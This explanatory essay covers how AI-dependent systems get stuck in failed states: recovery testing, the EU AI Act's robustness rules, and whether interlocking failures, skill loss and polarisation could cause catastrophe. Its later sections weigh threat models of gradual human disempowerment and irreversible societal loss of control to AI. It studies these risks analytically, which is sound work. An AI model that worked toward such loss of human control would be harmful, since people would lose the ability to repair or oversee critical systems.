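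Testers can summarize such a sweep as Wu and Huang did, by measuring the performance still missing at the end and the area between the path down and the path back. The area alone doesn't show whether a system recovered, because a system that lags behind each change can trace a large loop and still recover fully. *Controlling Long-Horizon Behavior in Language Model Agents with Explicit State Dynamics* (2026) uses similar measures for an agent's simulated mood during a conversation, comparing the fall with the recovery and recording the first turn at which the mood is positive again.

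Another test is to keep demand normal, add a temporary disturbance and observe the system after it ends. Huang and colleagues did this with a MongoDB database on three servers. It handled about 6,200 requests a second, and its clients waited three seconds and retried up to four times. They briefly took away most of the main server's processing power.

| Processing power removed | Duration | Normal load | Did the database recover? |
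|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 10 seconds | 6,200 a second | Yes |
| 80% | 10 seconds | 6,200 a second | No |
| 80% | 9 seconds | 6,200 a second | Yes |
| 80% | 10 seconds | 4,200 a second | Yes |

Each workload ran for 500 seconds to make sure that the failure was not just slow to clear. A tester who tried only the first disturbance would have approved the database, even though a disturbance one second longer or slightly stronger might have disabled it. Searching for the smallest disturbance that causes a lasting failure is therefore more useful than checking whether the system survives one chosen in advance.

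Once a test copy has failed, the tester can reset one part of its stored state at a time. For an agent, the tester could start several identical copies of the failed system and restore the instructions in one, the memory in another and the files in a third. If only the copy with restored memory recovers, the memory was keeping the system in the failed state. If none recovers, two parts may each be putting the other back into its failed state, so the tester has to try resetting combinations of parts. Three parts allow only seven possible resets, but ten allow 1,023, so the tester would need some idea of how the parts interact to choose which to try.

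Calculations can narrow the search. Alvaro and colleagues report that a load test of a cloud service can take a day or more to set up and run. Their software can take milliseconds to map a model server's likely behaviour. Arrows on the map show whether the queue tends to grow or shrink from each starting point. Farahbakhsh and colleagues built a similar tool, Nyx, which simulates the system after many random shocks and averages where it goes next. If two groups of arrows lead to different places, the system may be bistable. Both tools can find only loops that involve the parts engineers included in the model.

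### What such tests can miss

In 45 percent of the incidents that Huang and colleagues collected, the failure had several triggers, while a test usually applies one at a time. A fault can also stay hidden until conditions change. In July 2021, just before a long holiday weekend, Microsoft released code to its Azure cloud that used more processing power than it should have. Traffic was low, so the problem went unnoticed until people returned to work.

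Testers may also measure the wrong thing. Farahbakhsh and colleagues warn that a test designed to find overload can miss other failures, such as the gaming platform whose number of active servers kept rising and falling. An hourly average might look acceptable even though the system never settles. A small test copy can also mislead testers, because it may recover by chance.

Simulated users are another weakness, because real users may give up, complain or switch to a competitor. Google suggests testing some failures on a small part of the live service, with spare capacity ready in case the protections fail. This is more realistic but can harm real users. The Twitter failure began with a planned test of this kind on a service that had run for years. For recommenders and filters, the slowest parts of the loop may take months, as users change their habits and new models learn from the results.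 A few hours of testing before release cannot cover that, so some testing has to continue after deployment, with some users or posts kept outside the loop for comparison.

The simplest protection against these gaps is to keep normal demand below the recovery threshold, but that means paying for equipment that is usually idle. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* calls this economically infeasible for the clusters that train the largest AI models, because their owners design them to be as busy as possible. This argument may not apply to a hospital or emergency service that uses a small model, where an outage could cost far more than a few idle processors.

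### What the law requires

*Article 15* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, explicitly requires developers to address feedback loops in high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after they go on sale or into use. Developers must prevent a system's outputs, which may be biased, from influencing its later inputs, or at least minimize that risk, and they must take suitable measures against any such loops that remain.

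This describes the predictive policing loop almost exactly, since the software's choice of where to send patrols affects the crime records it learns from. It does not fit an overloaded model server, which does not learn from its traffic and need not produce biased answers. A more general sentence in the article requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including ones that arise from interaction with people or other systems. That would cover the overloaded server if the system counted as high-risk.

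The article is less specific about recovery. It mentions backup and fail-safe plans as one way to achieve robustness, but does not require them, set a time for recovery, or require developers to show that a system returns to normal after a disturbance. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in the Act's provisions on robustness.

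None of these duties apply yet, because an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them from August 2026. According to National Law Review, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The uses it names do not include film recommenders or spam filters. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 as the date for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

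Technical standards could turn the general wording into specific tests. A European standard on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, is still under development, according to a non-binding guide from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor. That standard would be a suitable place for a requirement to test how a system behaves after a disturbance ends, as well as during it.

The Act also provides for monitoring after release, partly to catch problems in systems that keep learning, and for reporting serious incidents to the authorities. The explanatory text in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER IX* defines these as incidents that cause death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, breaches of fundamental rights, or "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. If an AI system disrupted a power grid for ten hours and a restart then fixed it, the operator might argue that the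 disruption was not irreversible and did not need reporting on that ground. Yet a report of such an incident would be especially useful to other operators, because it could show what kept the system down and what brought it back.

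## Whether such failures could become catastrophic

A ten-hour power failure is serious, but people outside the failed system can still repair it. A catastrophe would require failures that spread through a whole society and leave nobody able to repair them. The argument that AI could bring this about has four premises:

1. AI systems in different sectors come to depend on one another, or on the same suppliers.
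2. One shock can then push several of them into a bad state at once.
3. Each failed system helps to keep the others failed.
4. People have lost the means to run things without AI.

If all four are true, removing the original cause will not restore human control. The society would be like the help desk after the company had corrected the bill, except that there would be no manager to clear the line.

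### Sudden collapse and slow drift

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) comes closest to this argument. It contrasts a sudden takeover by a superintelligent machine with "accumulative" risk, in which many smaller harms from AI weaken society until one trigger causes an irreversible collapse. In its main scenario, set in 2040, an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Years of fabricated news have left people too distrustful to cooperate, so governments cannot coordinate a response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

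In this threshold argument, gradual damage makes society vulnerable, and the trigger then causes it to collapse. The collapse would outlast the blackout only if it sustained itself or destroyed something irreplaceable, and most of the links in the scenario run in one direction, from blackout to crash to riot. Distrust is the most likely way for the collapse to sustain itself, because it prevents the cooperation that repairs need, and failed repairs would create more distrust. Kasirzadeh acknowledges that researchers still have to develop and validate dynamic models of such feedback.

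*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a slow loss of human influence that needs no trigger. It argues that economies and states serve people largely because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers. About 60 percent of US economic output goes to pay for labour. If AI does the work instead, companies and governments lose much of their reason to look after the public, even if every AI system does what its owner asks. The paper compares this to states funded by oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens.

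The two arguments imply different remedies. A bistable society needs a wide safety margin before the trigger and a large, coordinated push after it. A drift would start again after a reset because the conditions themselves have changed, so the remedy is to change the incentives, for example by taxing AI revenue to pay for human participation. Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, because companies and countries that ignore the limits gain an advantage.

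A drift could still end in a state that is hard to leave. If a government supports people who have lost their jobs to AI, they depend on the government while it no longer depends on their taxes. Automated policing could then stop the protests that might change this. Kulveit and colleagues list the location of any tipping points as an open question. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) puts both arguments under the heading "gradual loss of control", which hides the difference between them.

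### Failures that hold each other in place

Suppose a bank uses AI to check payments and an online shop uses it to answer customers. Each system can handle 100 cases an hour and normally gets 80. If the bank falls more than 100 cases behind, worried shoppers contact the shop, adding 40 cases an hour. If the shop falls that far behind, its customers complain to the bank, adding 40 cases an hour there.

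A fault at the bank leaves it 150 cases behind. The backlog shrinks by 20 an hour, so after two and a half hours it is down to 100. By then the shop is only 50 cases behind, and both recover. But if both use the same cloud provider, an outage there could leave each of them 150 behind. Each would then get 120 cases an hour and be able to handle only 100, so both backlogs would keep growing after the provider had recovered. Once they pass 200, clearing only the bank's backlog lets the shop's shrink for five hours. By then the bank is 100 behind again and the shop is still more than 100 behind, so both backlogs start to grow. The managers have to clear both backlogs together or block the extra cases in one direction.

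The failures sustain each other because each one sends the other system 40 extra cases an hour, and each system has spare capacity for only 20. In real cases, the second failure often does not feed back into the first. In the San Francisco blackout, for example, there is no sign that the stalled robotaxis kept the power off. The Amazon outage spread from one database to many other services, but the loop that kept it going was inside Amazon's own systems.

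A server's queue, a filter's training data and a lender's margin rules have little in common and fail in different ways, so one shock is unlikely to disable all three. If one did, these differences would make recovery harder, since each system would need its own kind of reset at about the same time.

Shared suppliers weaken the objection. According to *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026), seven large technology companies, including Alphabet, Microsoft and Nvidia, and a handful of others control leading AI research. This supports the first premise only indirectly, because it does not show how many hospitals, banks or power companies would stop working if one supplier failed. Models from different companies may also share weaknesses. In the experiments with groups of agents, most pairs of models tended to favour the same opinions, so separate organisations could get stuck on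 the same mistake.

### Whether people could take over the work

*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) collects some evidence of lost skills from earlier studies. After 12 weeks of AI-assisted colonoscopies, 19 experienced doctors had a 21 percent lower detection rate for precancerous growths when they worked without AI. Students who had used GPT-4 freely in four practice sessions scored 17 percent lower on an exam without it, but a version that gave hints instead of answers caused no decline. Among airline pilots accustomed to automation, 38 percent failed basic tests of situational awareness, although their manual flying skills had held up well.

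These losses are partial, so the fourth premise is not yet true in these fields. Doctors without AI would miss more growths, but they could still do the job. A complete loss is more likely where nobody learns the skill to begin with. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies and individuals to stop investing in skills that AI seems about to replace.

Dependence on AI could also be bistable. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) describes a population in which people tend to copy whichever way of working produces more value. Skills grow with practice and fade with AI use. Unaided work by a fully skilled person is worth 1. The value of AI-assisted work depends on the quality of the AI and falls by up to 0.25 as more people use it, because their results become alike.

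As the AI improves, most people keep working without it until its basic value passes 0.925. Then nearly everyone switches to it, and average skill collapses. They switch back only if the value falls below 0.325. An AI service that lost half its value in a crisis would therefore keep its users, who would be even worse off without it.

Skill loss creates the two states only if it outweighs the penalty for producing similar work. The trap is also weaker when people rarely change how they work, because those who work without AI stay skilled and could serve as a reserve in an emergency. But more varied AI output reduces the penalty for similar work, which makes widespread AI use harder to reverse. Using many different models might therefore make a shared failure less likely while deepening dependence on AI as a whole.

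Park and colleagues describe the loss of skill in their model as practically irreversible, but their equations support this only while AI remains available. If AI disappears, people have to practise, and their skill returns. When the researchers made people in the model 25 times worse at relearning from nothing, recovery took only 2.8 times as long. Without AI, the model shows a slow recovery rather than a self-sustaining failure, although patients and people who need food might not be able to wait. Park and colleagues acknowledge that current evidence supports the model's rates of forgetting but not its thresholds or two stable states.

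In the model, practicing without AI helps people keep their skills, but they need a lot of it. When AI was nearly as good as a fully skilled person, average skill settled at 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. Requiring people to do a fifth of their tasks without AI raised it to 0.31, and requiring two fifths raised it to 0.53. An annual drill would probably do little to preserve skills, though it could reveal how much people had lost.

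### Whether a crisis would bring people together

People have to cooperate to repair failures across many sectors, and a divided society may be unable to. In *Polarization and tipping points* (2021), Macy, Ma and colleagues simulated a legislature of 100 members in two equal parties. Members began with random positions on ten issues, then moved closer to colleagues who resembled them and away from those who differed too much.

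When party loyalty was high enough, the parties split into opposing camps. With intolerance of disagreement at 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, they reunited only after loyalty fell far below the level at which they split. With intolerance at 0.3, they stayed divided even when loyalty fell to zero.

To represent a shared threat, such as a pandemic, the researchers added an issue on which everyone agreed at first. This nearly always reunited the legislature when the issue was important enough, but when its importance was low, members soon disagreed about it too. At intermediate levels of importance, the outcome depended on luck and on how divided the members already were. At one setting, the legislature had an even chance of recovering.

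Macy and colleagues say that their model is not meant to predict real events. They report that an earlier model, from *The evolution of polarization in the legislative branch of government*, predicted voting in 30 US Congresses well. That model also has a threshold above which the outcome depends on the starting point. But predicting votes well does not show that polarisation would persist after its causes had gone.

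In other models too, polarisation is easier to start than to reverse. Törnberg, Andersson and colleagues (2021) found in *Modeling the emergence of affective polarization in the social media society* that restoring earlier conditions did not readily reunite a fragmented society. In *Polarization under rising inequality and economic decline*, people remain divided because nobody gains by cooperating first, though an outside crisis such as a war may end the division.

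Social spiders are a clear observed example of social hysteresis. *Social tipping points in animal societies* reports that spiders in a colony start fighting each other above 31°C and calm down only when the temperature falls below 27 or 28°C. The evidence for social hysteresis in people is much less direct.

The Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 tested how Israelis respond to a shared threat. Feinstein and Ben-David (2026), in *United or Divided?*, surveyed Jewish Israelis that spring, during a bitter dispute over judicial reform, and again after the attack. In the later survey, nearly all supported air strikes on Gaza, and trust in the army stayed high. But only about a third were satisfied with Prime Minister Netanyahu, roughly the same as before. During the 2014 Gaza war, his approval had doubled to about two thirds.

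This only partly supports the pessimistic models. The threat did not unite people behind the government, but they still backed an emergency response by an institution they trusted. The study covers one country and did not test whether the division would last if its causes went away. Attitudes can also recover without a crisis. *Rapidly diverging public trust in science in the United States* notes that earlier large changes in overall trust never lasted more than two or three years, though it is unclear whether the latest divide will fade too.

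### Nobody outside to reset a society

In many of the known cases, somebody outside the failed system ended the failure, as Amazon's engineers and Waymo's staff did. The failures lasted between minutes and months. This record is reassuring about local failures, but it comes from a time when few essential services depended on AI. The people who made the repairs also had electricity and working phones. If a whole society failed, nobody would be outside the failure with the power and phones needed to repair it.

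However, Jedlička points out that the United States, China and the European Union have different institutions and are adopting AI at different speeds, so a uniform worldwide outcome is unlikely. A country whose systems still worked could help one whose systems had failed, provided the two did not rely on the same suppliers.

Past civilisations have also collapsed without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more connected, and gives the example of Covid-19, which quickly disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic shows that a shock can spread worldwide, but it is poor evidence that such damage sustains itself, because travel and trade largely recovered.

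Jedlička mainly criticizes Kasirzadeh, as well as Kulveit and colleagues, for considering only feedback that makes matters worse. People also resist, as English textile workers did when they smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and as unions in creative industries have done by striking for rules on AI. The criticism is partly unfair. Kasirzadeh allows for temporary recoveries and argues that society's ability to correct itself weakens as damage builds up. Kulveit and colleagues also discuss strikes and protests, but expect them to lose force once AI can replace both workers and police.

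It remains disputed whether people will act while companies and governments still need them. Jedlička does not assume that resistance would calm things down, because people who lose their jobs to AI could come into conflict with those whose income depends on it, and that conflict could itself cause major disruption.

### What would have to be measured

Suppose each of the four premises has a 50 percent chance of being true, given that the ones before it are. The chance that all four are true is 0.5⁴, or about 6 percent. If each has a 20 percent chance, the result is 0.2⁴, or 0.16 percent, about 40 times lower. Nobody has the data to choose between these figures, so any single estimate of the risk is mostly guesswork.

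To assess the first premise, governments would need to know which essential services rely on each model and cloud provider, and which services would stop if that model or provider failed. Even financial regulators were only beginning to monitor AI use in late 2025.

The second and third premises depend on how much extra work each failing service creates for the others and how much spare capacity they have, as in the example of the bank and the shop. Operators could measure both by disabling linked test systems at the same time and then ending the fault.

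Hospitals and power companies could test the fourth premise by working without AI for a day and recording how much of their normal work they complete. Repeating this over several days would show how fast people relearn, which matters as much as how much they have forgotten. Continuing surveys like the Israeli one for years after a crisis could show whether cooperation returns.

Kasirzadeh also calls for early warning signals, although these can miss a sudden shock, as the yeast experiments showed.

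Slow drift needs different measurements. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of economic output and of major corporate decisions. To find out whether the drift can reverse, researchers could study whether staff regained their influence in organisations that cut back their use of AI.
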